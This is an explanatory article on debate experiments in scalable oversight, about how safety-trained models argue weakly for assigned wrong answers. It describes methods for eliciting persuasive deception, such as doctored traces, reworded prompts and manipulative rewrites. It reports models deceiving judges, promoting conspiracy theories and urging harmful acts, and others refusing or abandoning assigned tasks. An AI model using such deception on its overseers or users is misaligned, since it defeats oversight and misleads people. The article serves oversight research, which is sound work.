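# Weak dishonest play by safety-trained language models in debate experiments

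## How debate experiments assign a model the wrong answer

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people or models checking their work. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge with less information or less skill chooses between them. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to give accurate feedback on work the supervisor could not check alone. In most published tests, the experimenter already knows the right answer and assigns one model to defend it and the other to defend a wrong answer. The models are usually commercial assistants whose developers have trained them to be honest, and this training conflicts with defending a wrong answer.

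### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. The agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't need to know about passport processing beforehand, because each agent has a reason to bring up whatever weakens the other's case.

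Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Training models to win debates against copies of themselves might then produce honest models, even on questions whose answers no human knows.

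### Why both sides have to play well

The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end of a game and learn something about who played better. The final score is evidence about the opening moves only if both players were strong. If the loser blundered throughout, the winner could have won just as easily with a bad opening.

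The mathematics has the same dependence. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 when it sides with Alice. In a debate of two moves on a question q, Alice makes a statement x, Bob makes a reply y, and Alice's answer stands if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if some statement x survives every possible reply y. Longer debates add more alternating quantifiers. When the number of moves can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The judge itself needs only polynomial time. The work is done by the words "every possible reply". If Bob always finds the best reply, his failure shows that all the other replies would have failed too. If he makes a poor one, his failure shows that Alice's statement survives that one reply, and very little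 follows about the rest.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) state the condition explicitly in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines the argument a developer might one day make that a debate-trained system is safe to use. They require that when both debaters play their best responses, both are honest, so that no dishonest answer, including the best-argued one, would have earned either of them more reward. They also require this to hold for debaters with realistic limits on computation. They therefore count deliberate underperformance in training as a threat to the whole argument, because a model might avoid certain strong counterarguments and training would not reinforce arguments it hadn't tried.

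Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set a stricter standard. They designed protocols in which the honest strategy succeeds with a polynomial number of simulation steps, even if the dishonest strategy uses exponentially many and so has far more computing power.

Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system plays perfectly, and they ask only that the two debaters be roughly equal in strength. They worried about a dishonest debater so strong that its opponent could not refute it. The opposite mismatch is also a problem for experimenters, because a weak dishonest debater loses whether or not lying is hard.

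"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with a capable liar. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a neural network, saw only the six pixels they revealed. One player argued for the true digit and the other had to commit in advance to a false one. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with debate. Both players were search algorithms that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. The liar tried all nine false digits on each image and was counted as winning if any of them fooled the judge. Because a search algorithm has no reluctance to lie, the result is a fair test of the paper's central claim, though only for recognizing handwritten digits.

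### A standard experiment with language models

Experiments in natural language need questions that have definite answers but leave something to argue about. Many use QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One question about a story is "What is Russell's greatest fear?" The correct answer is being lost and alone, and the wrong options are being disappointed, losing his mind, and living forever.

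Some annotators read each passage without a time limit, while others had 45 seconds to skim it and answer. Questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong form a HARD subset. The untimed annotators also marked which wrong option was the best distractor. This rating is useful to debate researchers, who need a wrong answer that a debater can plausibly defend.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran what is now a typical version:

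1. The researchers choose a hard question about a science-fiction story. They keep it only if every unhurried annotator answered correctly and fewer than half of the hurried ones did. They cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor.

2. Two copies of one model receive the story, the rules and one answer each. Their prompts are nearly identical and do not reveal which answer is right.

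3. Both copies write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. Each can first reason in a private scratchpad that nobody else in the debate sees.

4. A program checks every marked quotation against the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Exact matches get a "verified" tag and everything else an "unverified" one.

5. The debaters read each other's arguments and write again, for three rounds in total.

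6. The judge reads the transcript, with instructions to trust only verified quotes, and picks an answer. A model acting as judge does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because such judges tend to favour one position on the page.

The copy assigned the correct answer is called the honest debater and the copy assigned the incorrect answer is called the dishonest debater, regardless of what either believes. The dishonest debater can usually tell that its answer is wrong, however, since GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct answer 92.5% of the time when given the full story and the two answers.

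The judge never sees the story that the debaters can read. This gap, known as information asymmetry, stands in for the larger gap in ability that researchers expect between future systems and their supervisors. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, applied this setup to QuALITY, mostly with human debaters. Their judges had little idea at the start which answer was right. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance. The debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

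Khan and colleagues point out that without the quote tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not find out. With the tool, the debater has to work from the real text, choosing passages that suggest the wrong answer and omitting those that rule it out. The debater needs some skill and some willingness to mislead to do this well.

### What researchers compare debate with

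The outcome measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, it was 76% for model judges and 88% for human judges. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline.

The simplest comparison is the naive baseline, in which the judge sees the question and the two options but no arguments. Guessing would give 50%. A higher figure suggests that the judge can tell the answer from the options alone or has seen the text before. Khan and colleagues measured 48% for model judges and 60% for humans. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an earlier experiment at Anthropic in which the equivalent "blind judge" scored 67.2% before any training. The judge who read the debaters' arguments scored 73.1%, only about six points higher.

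The other usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer to a judge, who may ask questions. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned the consultant the correct answer half of the time, and doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge had as much to read per round as in a debate.

Consultancy was meant as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training AI assistants. In RLHF, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF rewards whatever sounds true. A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half of the time makes this danger explicit but also exaggerates it, since an ordinary assistant may well be right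 more than half of the time.

The even split also makes the comparison between debate and consultancy fair. A debate always contains one right answer and one wrong one, so the judge starts at even odds, and the split gives a consultancy judge the same odds. Khan and colleagues ran a consultancy for each of the two answers to every question and averaged the accuracies, so a judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50%.

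### Why not let the models choose?

In the game as Irving and colleagues intended it, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In experiments, however, two copies of one model reading the same story will often agree, which leaves the judge nothing to decide. Assigning the answers guarantees that one side is wrong. It also lets researchers imitate an untrustworthy model, the case oversight exists to handle, without having to find or build one.

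Some designs do not assign the model an answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had one copy of a model solve mathematics problems and another copy criticise the solutions. Neither copy was assigned a side, although the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) introduced open debate, in which the model under study defends its own answer.

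Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) still used assignment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a true statement about little-known developments in science and technology, and the other copy a false one. They also required each copy to keep the same general stance on the topic throughout, because debaters "are fine-tuned to be truthful and might otherwise converge toward a shared position".

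Irving and colleagues foresaw this difficulty for human debaters. They thought assigning in advance who lies would be especially useful in experiments with people, who might be "intrinsically inclined to tell the truth in ways ML agents would not be". Their guess about ML agents was reasonable in 2018, when the available agents were search algorithms and game players, but it describes today's assistants rather poorly.

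After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it safety training, including RLHF, to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Developers now write down the character they are aiming for. Anthropic does this in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which has a central role in training its models. In principle, arguing an assigned side in a debate need not conflict with honesty. Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for what a speaker says while openly playing devil's advocate or another character, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists these among the cases where a false statement is acceptable. In practice, a safety-trained model may treat the assigned answer as a falsehood to avoid. In 2023, refusal to argue for the incorrect answer was already one of the main things Radhakrishnan hoped not to see, and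 Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer.

When the debater assigned the wrong answer concedes, the judge's task is easy, so judge accuracy rises and debate looks effective. But debate is meant to expose a model that defends a falsehood as well as it can, and high judge accuracy against a reluctant debater is weak evidence that debate would do so. It is hard to work out how much of debate's measured benefit comes from this reluctance, and to find dishonest debaters that try to win.

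## What conceding, hedging and refusing look like in debate transcripts

A model that has to defend a wrong answer can weaken its own side by refusing to take part, admitting that its answer is wrong, arguing for its opponent's answer, defending its own too vaguely for a judge to check, or contradicting itself under questioning. Khan and colleagues called this tendency a "self-defeating bias". Their debaters and consultants often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, even when the prompt told them not to. Models defending the correct answer conceded much less often.

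Khan and colleagues worked mainly with the QuALITY dataset, where it is fairly easy to argue for a wrong answer because a long story usually has a few passages that seem to support the best distractor. They had more trouble with datasets such as MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Building a convincing case for a wrong answer to these questions can be very hard, and debaters who could not do it often gave up.

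### Refusals, concessions and changes of side

Refusal is the easiest form to spot because the model produces no argument. In some of Khan and colleagues' experiments, a second model criticised a debater's draft and the debater then revised it. Claude 2.1 occasionally declined to revise, citing ethical reasons. In those cases, the researchers gave the judge the original draft.

When a debater concedes explicitly, the judge reads the concession. *Arguing for the Truth?*, a small course project by Mester, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debate 50 questions, half of them from MMLU, with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge. The prompts for the MMLU questions told the debaters to act as experts in the subject. On algebra, college mathematics and physics, several debaters put the standards of the subject ahead of defending their assigned answer. "It would be unethical to argue for an incorrect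 answer," one wrote. In a note to the human evaluator, Claude acknowledged that it had been told to hold its position but explained that a mathematician has to admit when an argument is definitely wrong. In other debates, the debater with the wrong answer admitted the mistake and suggested that the two sides work out the right answer together.

Debaters who changed their minds did not always move to the correct answer. In several of Mester's debates, both sides dropped their assigned answers, and some debaters moved to an answer that was not among the options. Mester used only five questions per MMLU subject and chose the wrong options at random, so some were probably hopeless to defend. The transcripts illustrate conceding well but can't show how common it is.

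Concessions can also be small. A debater defending a wrong answer to a mathematics problem has to put an error somewhere in its working, and Khan and colleagues found that debaters sometimes did this and then pointed out the error themselves. Other debaters gave themselves away by accident when they revised a draft after criticism. The version sent to the judge was not supposed to mention the critique, but debaters with the wrong answer mentioned it more often than debaters with the right one, so Khan and colleagues began to filter out any argument containing the word "critique".

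A debater can also argue its opponent's case without saying it has changed sides. Khan and colleagues list unintended support for the other side among the common faults in their debaters' arguments. Carro and colleagues required a fixed general stance to guard against a subtler version, in which the debater assigned the false statement seems to defend it but in effect agrees with its opponent.

Such drift can have causes other than reluctance to lie. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from a language model. The model sometimes argued for the correct answer after guessing a wrong one itself. Reluctance to lie doesn't explain this inconsistency, because arguing for its own guess would not have been lying.

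Some weakness doesn't show in the transcript. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side four models favoured on 145 subjective questions, such as moral dilemmas, then had the models debate both sides in front of another model. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they favoured. Yet when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against that model's own view as better written, especially for clarity and relevance. The questions have no right answers, so the result is about models arguing for positions they disbelieve, not positions that are false. It still suggests that researchers who search transcripts for concessions will miss some of the weakness.

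### The New York University coding pilots

Hedging and self-contradiction are clearest in two pilot experiments by the Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU), described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. Earlier experiments had given debaters a story that the judge could not read. The NYU team instead wanted debaters who understood the material better than the judge did, so they asked people with no programming experience to judge questions about code. They reasoned that a non-programmer facing a capable coding model is a little like a human expert facing a superhuman model.

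The team hired five judges who had all judged debates for Khan and colleagues. Each question showed a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs. One output was real, and GPT-4 had been instructed to invent a plausible alternative. The team ran both debates and consultancies, and picked at random which output each consultant argued for. The judges could question the models and use a search engine to check facts about Python.

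Both sides received the same prompts. The team had first tried separate prompts, but these always produced large differences in style or formatting between the correct and incorrect debaters, which a judge could have learned to use to spot the liar.

The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo and questions from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The second used Claude 3 Opus and harder, "interview"-level questions from the APPS dataset. In each pilot, every judge completed two debates and two consultancies drawn from the same four questions, for a total of ten debates and ten consultancies per pilot.

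| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters and consultants | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Questions | HumanEval | APPS |
| Debates judged correctly | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Consultancies judged correctly | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average confidence in the right answer: debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average confidence in the right answer: consultancy | 82% | 70% |
| with a correct consultant | 84% | 65.6% |
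| with a wrong consultant | 80% | 87.5% |

The samples are far too small to show which protocol is more accurate, though the judges did slightly better with one model that might be lying than with two models exposing each other's mistakes. For eight correct judgements out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 44% to 97%. If the two protocols were equally accurate, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that both of the first pilot's errors came from debates. The judgements also weren't independent, because five people made all of them and each pilot had only four questions. The judges' explanations of their decisions are more informative than the scores.

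### Two easy questions

One function in the first pilot counts palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. It takes a number, checks every positive whole number below it, and returns the count of even palindromes followed by the count of odd ones. With an input of 12, it checks 1 to 11 and finds four even palindromes (2, 4, 6 and 8) and six odd ones (1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11), so it returns (4, 6).

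The opposing debater had to defend [10, 2], meaning ten even palindromes and two odd ones. It began by claiming that even numbers have "a higher propensity to be palindromic", then called this claim incorrect in its next turn. The judge reported that the debater also admitted outright that its answer was implausible, and "couldn't recover well from it".

Honesty training probably doesn't explain all of this, because the position was very hard to defend. There are only five even numbers below 12, so ten even palindromes are impossible, and a judge could work that out without knowing any Python. A model determined to lie would also have struggled here, though it presumably would not have volunteered that its answer was implausible.

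Another function splits a text into sentences and counts how many begin with the word "I" followed by a space. Given "Hello world", it returns 0. A consultant had to defend the answer 1, and the judge kept asking it for a justification. The consultant replied that the function looked for the "essence of sentence initiation rather than the literal presence of characters". It said "Hello world" met the condition through a "unique, conceptual logic", as part of a "metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings". The judge noticed how often the consultant used words like "metaphorically" and "abstract", found no solid evidence for its claims, and chose 0.

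This consultant never made a specific claim about what the code does, but it also never conceded, so a researcher counting concessions would have recorded a normal defence. The NYU team found this vagueness typical of GPT-4 Turbo, even when they prompted it for concrete statements about the code and the values of its variables.

Because the judges did not know Python, a committed dishonest debater could have done much better by inventing a version of the language, with its own consistent rules, in which the wrong output was right. For example, it could have claimed that Python counts any text without a full stop as one match. The models made little use of this opportunity to lie. The NYU team expected this kind of lie to be possible whenever judges did not check facts elsewhere, and the judges hardly used the search engine. One judge searched only for a variable name, which could not have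 helped.

In a debate about the same function, a debater assigned to attack its opponent's answer of zero argued for that answer instead in its second and third turns. The judge took the two models' agreement as a clear sign that the answer was zero.

Both wrong judgements in the first pilot's debates came from a single question, about a function that takes a number and a base and appears to rewrite the number in that base. The number 8 written in base 3 is 22, which was one of the two options. But the function subtracts the base on each pass instead of dividing by it, so it returns 222. If the ten debates were spread evenly over the four questions, two or three were about this function, so the judges may have got most of them wrong. It is also the only one of the four questions with a plausible argument for the wrong answer. Two errors are weak evidence, but they fit Khan and colleagues'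 experience that debaters defend a wrong answer better when the material contains something they can use to argue for it.

### Claude 3 Opus and the harder questions

Because the judges scored perfectly in the first pilot's consultancies, the team moved to harder questions. They switched to Claude 3 Opus at the same time, which created a new problem because it refused to argue for the wrong answer if anything in the prompt suggested lying or misleading the judge. The team had to remove every such instruction, which left them few ways to ask for a persuasive lie. On the easy HumanEval questions, where Opus usually knew the right output, it often refused or switched to arguing for the correct answer.

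Refusals and side-switching became less of a problem with the APPS questions, but the debaters defending the correct answer made many more mistakes. This trade-off complicates the design of such experiments. When a question is easy enough for the honest debater to explain reliably, the dishonest debater can identify its assigned answer as wrong, and it refuses or switches sides. A question hard enough to prevent this may also be too hard for the honest debater to tell which answer is correct.

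The team also tried giving the debater on the wrong side specific false values to cite, so that it didn't have to make them up. They recorded an execution trace for each function, a step-by-step list of the values its variables take as the program runs, and included it in the prompts. For the wrong side, they had a separate copy of Opus rewrite the trace so that it led to the wrong output. The team saw a slight improvement in the arguments, but the models still made obvious mistakes.

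One APPS function checks whether a string can be separated into complete copies of the word "croak". The string "crocroakak" can, because it contains two copies with their letters interleaved. A debater defending an output of −1 first blamed line 15 of the code, then line 31, then line 12, and its explanation of line 12 did not match the string. The judge found both copies and chose the other debater, who had argued consistently. In a consultancy on a different function, the consultant stated that 14 is less than 5 and would not explain itself when asked, and the judge decided it was lying.

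Claiming that 14 is less than 5 looks more like incompetence than reluctance. A model that tries hard to lie but gets the arithmetic wrong can produce much the same transcript as a model that is reluctant to lie. Concessions and refusals are good evidence of reluctance, but contradictions are ambiguous, particularly when debaters with the correct answer also contradict themselves. The NYU team thought debaters with the wrong answer were perhaps slightly less consistent, but they saw so many inconsistent debaters with the correct answer that they doubted judges could rely on the difference.

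The judges relied on consistency anyway. One judge, who was not very confident, believed a consultant because it gave the same list of values however the judge phrased the question. The consultant was right that the function returns 2. But a dishonest consultant could easily repeat one list of numbers too, especially if it had a doctored trace, so a judge who trusts consistent answers would be easy to fool.

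### When nobody believes the lone liar

The team used consultancy in these pilots both as a comparison and to check that the experiment was valid. They wanted to study models that can exploit a large gap in expertise, which should be easiest for a lone consultant because no opponent corrects it. If the consultant still can't mislead a non-programmer about code, the experiment has no deception for debate to overcome.

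Consultancy accuracy also limits how much improvement debate can show, because debate can add at most the difference between that accuracy and 100%. In the first pilot, consultancy accuracy was already 100%, leaving no room for improvement.

The judges' average confidences show how few lies they faced. In the second pilot, their average confidence in the right answer was 70% over all ten consultancies, 65.6% with correct consultants and 87.5% with wrong ones. Only a split of eight correct consultants and two wrong ones gives these figures. An average of 87.5% over two judgements means that neither was below 75%, so both judges rejected the wrong consultant. The pilot's one consultancy error must therefore have been a judge disbelieving a truthful consultant. The same calculation for the first pilot gives five correct consultants and five wrong ones, and the judges got all ten right.

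Across both pilots, seven consultants defended a wrong answer and none fooled anyone. That is a small sample, and if each had a one-in-three chance of success, all seven would still fail about 6% of the time.

The NYU team concluded that the setting was not valid and did not count it as a negative result for debate. This seems right, and it seems equally wrong to count the debates' 80% accuracy in debate's favour. They dropped the project in that form, mainly because they could not get the models to argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions and both sides made too many mistakes on hard ones. They hoped that models without the usual honesty training would do better.

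Consultancy accuracy may also have been high because the judges did not need help. One judge in the first pilot reported working through the computation alone and arriving at one of the two answers. The team tested only debate and consultancy, so there is no score for unaided judges for comparison. Some consultants may therefore have failed because a careful non-programmer could solve the question. The check's result is the same with either cause, because an experiment is also a poor test of debate if its judges can find the answer alone.

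The check is most useful when applied to other experiments. Khan and colleagues' human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies. In 74% of those errors, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to draw out key evidence, which the consultant had typically omitted by quoting the story selectively. The consultant was GPT-4 Turbo, the same model that resorted to metaphor about "Hello world", so a model that lies poorly about code can evidently lie fairly well about science fiction. However, Khan and colleagues had it write 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive.

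Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, also passes the check, at least on factual questions. When Carro and colleagues used it as the consultant, human judges were right 51.25% of the time before the consultancy and 48.75% afterwards. A score near 50% is ambiguous, because it could come from judges who ignore every consultant or from judges who believe every one. The results for model judges are clearer. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a correct general belief about the topic. These judges were right 92% of the time before the consultancies and 75% afterwards, so the consultants had talked a good number of well-informed judges out of the right answer.

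## Why safety-trained models argue poorly for answers they think are wrong

Transcripts often leave it unclear why a debater defended a wrong answer badly. The model may be unwilling to argue for something it considers false, because its developers trained it to be honest. It may be willing but lack the skill or knowledge to build a convincing false case. Or the answer may have no good case, so even an expert liar would lose to a competent opponent.

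More than one of these explanations can apply to the same debate. In principle, researchers can tell them apart by changing the debater while keeping the question, the opponent and the judge the same. Each explanation predicts a different effect on how well the debater defends the wrong answer:

| Change to the debater | If the model was unwilling | If it lacked skill or knowledge | If the answer has no good case |
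|---|---|---|---|
| Remove its honesty training | Argues better | No change | No change |
| Convince it that the wrong answer is right | Argues better | No change | No change |
| Replace it with a more capable model that had the same training | No change, or more concessions | Argues better | No change |

A more capable model might concede more often because it would recognise more wrong answers as wrong.

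### Which kinds of weakness inflate results

If the dishonest debater was unwilling or unskilled, judges may make more mistakes with later models than the experiment suggested, because those models may be more willing to deceive or better at it. But if the wrong answer has no good case, a more skilled debater would also lose, and the judges' high accuracy reflects the advantage of truth that debate relies on.

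Debaters' lack of skill inflates the judge's accuracy only when it weakens the case for the wrong answer more than the case for the right one. If neither debater understands the question, the judge reads two poor arguments and has to guess. Arguing for the truth may also be an advantage on some kinds of questions but not on others. Nobody can make a good case that there are ten even numbers below 12, but many false claims about history or medicine have some evidence that seems to support them.

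### The case for blaming RLHF

Khan and colleagues were not surprised that their debaters conceded, because RLHF encourages honesty. RLHF also rewards answers that look good to people, which are often the correct ones, whereas a debater sometimes has to make an incorrect answer look plausible. RLHF may therefore weaken dishonest debaters by making them reluctant to argue for wrong answers and giving them little practice at it.

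The researchers' best evidence for reluctance is that the prompt's wording matters. They advise against telling a debater that its answer is wrong or that it should use deceptive strategies, because this makes RLHF-trained models more likely to defeat themselves. When they reworded a small part of the consultant's prompt, the consultant conceded on another 3% of the questions. The model's knowledge and the evidence in the stories stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. Claude 3 Opus caused similar problems in the coding pilots.

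Reluctance is a less complete explanation for MMLU, the exam questions on which debaters often gave up because they could not build a convincing argument. The main problem there may be that the model has no good case, and honesty only affects what it does next. A less honest model would bluff, but the judge might see through it. Changing the prompts did not solve the problem. Khan and colleagues believed, but did not show, that helpful-only models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful or deceptive requests, would do better on such questions.

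Khan and colleagues also saw debaters fail because they lacked knowledge. GPT-4 could already answer more than 70% of the questions in their earlier datasets without any debate, which left debate less room to help. They therefore tried GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer with an internet search. GPT-4 got fewer than 40% of these right. But the debaters did not help the judge choose the correct answer here either, because they "lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive argument". Khan and colleagues describe this finding as anecdotal.

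Honesty training doesn't explain the GPQA failures well, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell which side is wrong. The failures didn't make debate look better than it was, because ignorance also hurt the debater with the correct answer. Lack of skill is more likely to inflate results on questions of medium difficulty, where a model can explain the right answer but can't make a clever argument for the wrong one.

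Lack of skill can limit debate even when nobody has to lie. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both debaters argued for their own positions. One proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but reluctance to lie cannot explain the two failures.

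### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Most debate experiments treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar. In their 2025 work on subjective questions, Carro and colleagues objected that lying also requires the speaker to believe the claim is false, so they measured models' beliefs before the debates.

The researchers collected 300 subjective questions. Of these, 250 were moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction, and 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then paraphrased the questions and discarded any on which a model gave inconsistent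 answers, which left 145.

Every model debated every other model on both sides of each question. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and the prompts forbade conceding. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model. Carro and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, skill scores calculated from wins and losses. When both sides argued simultaneously, o3 scored 111, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13, GPT-4o scored −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −88. The researchers then rated each model separately for arguing with and against its beliefs. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The pattern also held in consultancy.

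Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But as they acknowledge, RLHF had encouraged the debaters to be honest, so the models may have held back when they argued against their beliefs.

The judge's own views are a bigger problem. Some of the questions have an obvious answer for a safety-trained model, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. Haiku, the judge, is also safety-trained, so it probably agreed with the debaters on many questions before reading any arguments. On average, it picked the same side of a question in 84.5% of its judgements of simultaneous debates, even though different models took turns defending that side. Carro and colleagues suspect that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

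Agreement between judge and debaters could create a large advantage by itself. Suppose that models argue equally well for both sides, and that the side Haiku usually picks is always the one the debaters believe. A model arguing for its belief would then win 84.5% of the time. This corresponds to an Elo advantage of

400 × log₁₀(0.845 / 0.155) ≈ 295 points,

which is more than the 199 points between the best and worst models. The real overlap was presumably smaller, but even a partial overlap would matter. Having every model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but does not remove this advantage, because the side Haiku favours stays the same whoever defends it. A better test would measure Haiku's beliefs as well and look at the questions on which it disagreed with the debaters.

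The ratings of argument quality also suggest that the judge was biased. GPT-5-chat was not told which arguments went against a model's own belief, but it rated them higher on evidence, clarity and relevance. They also contained more attacks on the opponent. If the models had been holding back or struggling, these arguments should have been worse.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which may seem better. They are unsure whether this applies to models. A simpler possibility is that an unpopular position needs more explanation and evidence. But GPT-5-chat compared single arguments, so it could have missed weaknesses that appear over a whole debate.

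When Carro and colleagues described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model and let the model choose a side, it often chose the judge's. This is evidence against the idea that models are generally unwilling to argue for positions they reject. However, arguing for a side it disagrees with in a moral dilemma may be easier for a model than defending a false statement of fact.

### How good a case can a wrong answer have?

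Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied debates about detective stories, which have a right answer but leave room for argument. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had thought that suspect guilty. Both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, using extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (people's tendency to rely on the first information they receive).

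In a study with 369 people, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six test models in the intended direction, so manipulation selected less carefully might have a smaller effect.

The result shows that a debater can strengthen the case for a wrong answer without new evidence. It does not show that truth has no advantage, because both sides could use the techniques. If safety-trained models avoid manipulative techniques, a researcher could wrongly conclude that they had no good arguments to make.

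False claims can be as persuasive as true ones when nobody replies to them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), almost 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. One experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost almost all its safeguards through further training. It raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size was not statistically significant.

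In a debate, an opponent would have challenged the false claims, and there is some evidence that this would help. After the model had argued for a theory, participants had a second conversation in which another copy of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But by then Costello and colleagues had told them that the earlier conversation was misleading, which a debate judge would not know.

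### Whether newer models still resist

Models can drift towards their own views even when they are playing a character, which is hardly dishonest. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) describes experiments in which a language model played Republicans and Democrats discussing political issues. Over a conversation, the characters moved towards the opinions the model gave when it had no political role. On most issues, those opinions were closer to the Democrats', so the Republican character moved more. Characters also drifted this way when they talked to others with similar politics. When the researchers fine-tuned the model towards a Republican viewpoint, its characters' behaviour shifted to match. This suggests that a model's own view can weaken its argument for an assigned view, even without a rule against lying.

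More recent models often argue readily for false claims. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) reports that many leading models attempted harmful persuasion when simply asked, although their developers' policies prohibit it. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to convince a user of the chemtrail conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft trails contain secretly sprayed chemicals. Claude Opus 4 was more selective, and tried to persuade users towards illegal or violent activity in about 30% of cases in the clearly harmful categories.

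Costello and colleagues also tested four of the most advanced models available at the time, with their normal safeguards. The prompts explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. These were the results when the models had instructions to argue for a conspiracy theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief |
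|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. If it behaved like this in debates, it would often switch sides when it had to defend the wrong answer, making the judge's task easy. The other three models would probably concede much less. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief at least as much as Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, though a much smaller share of its claims were false, so a model doesn't have to lie constantly to be persuasive.

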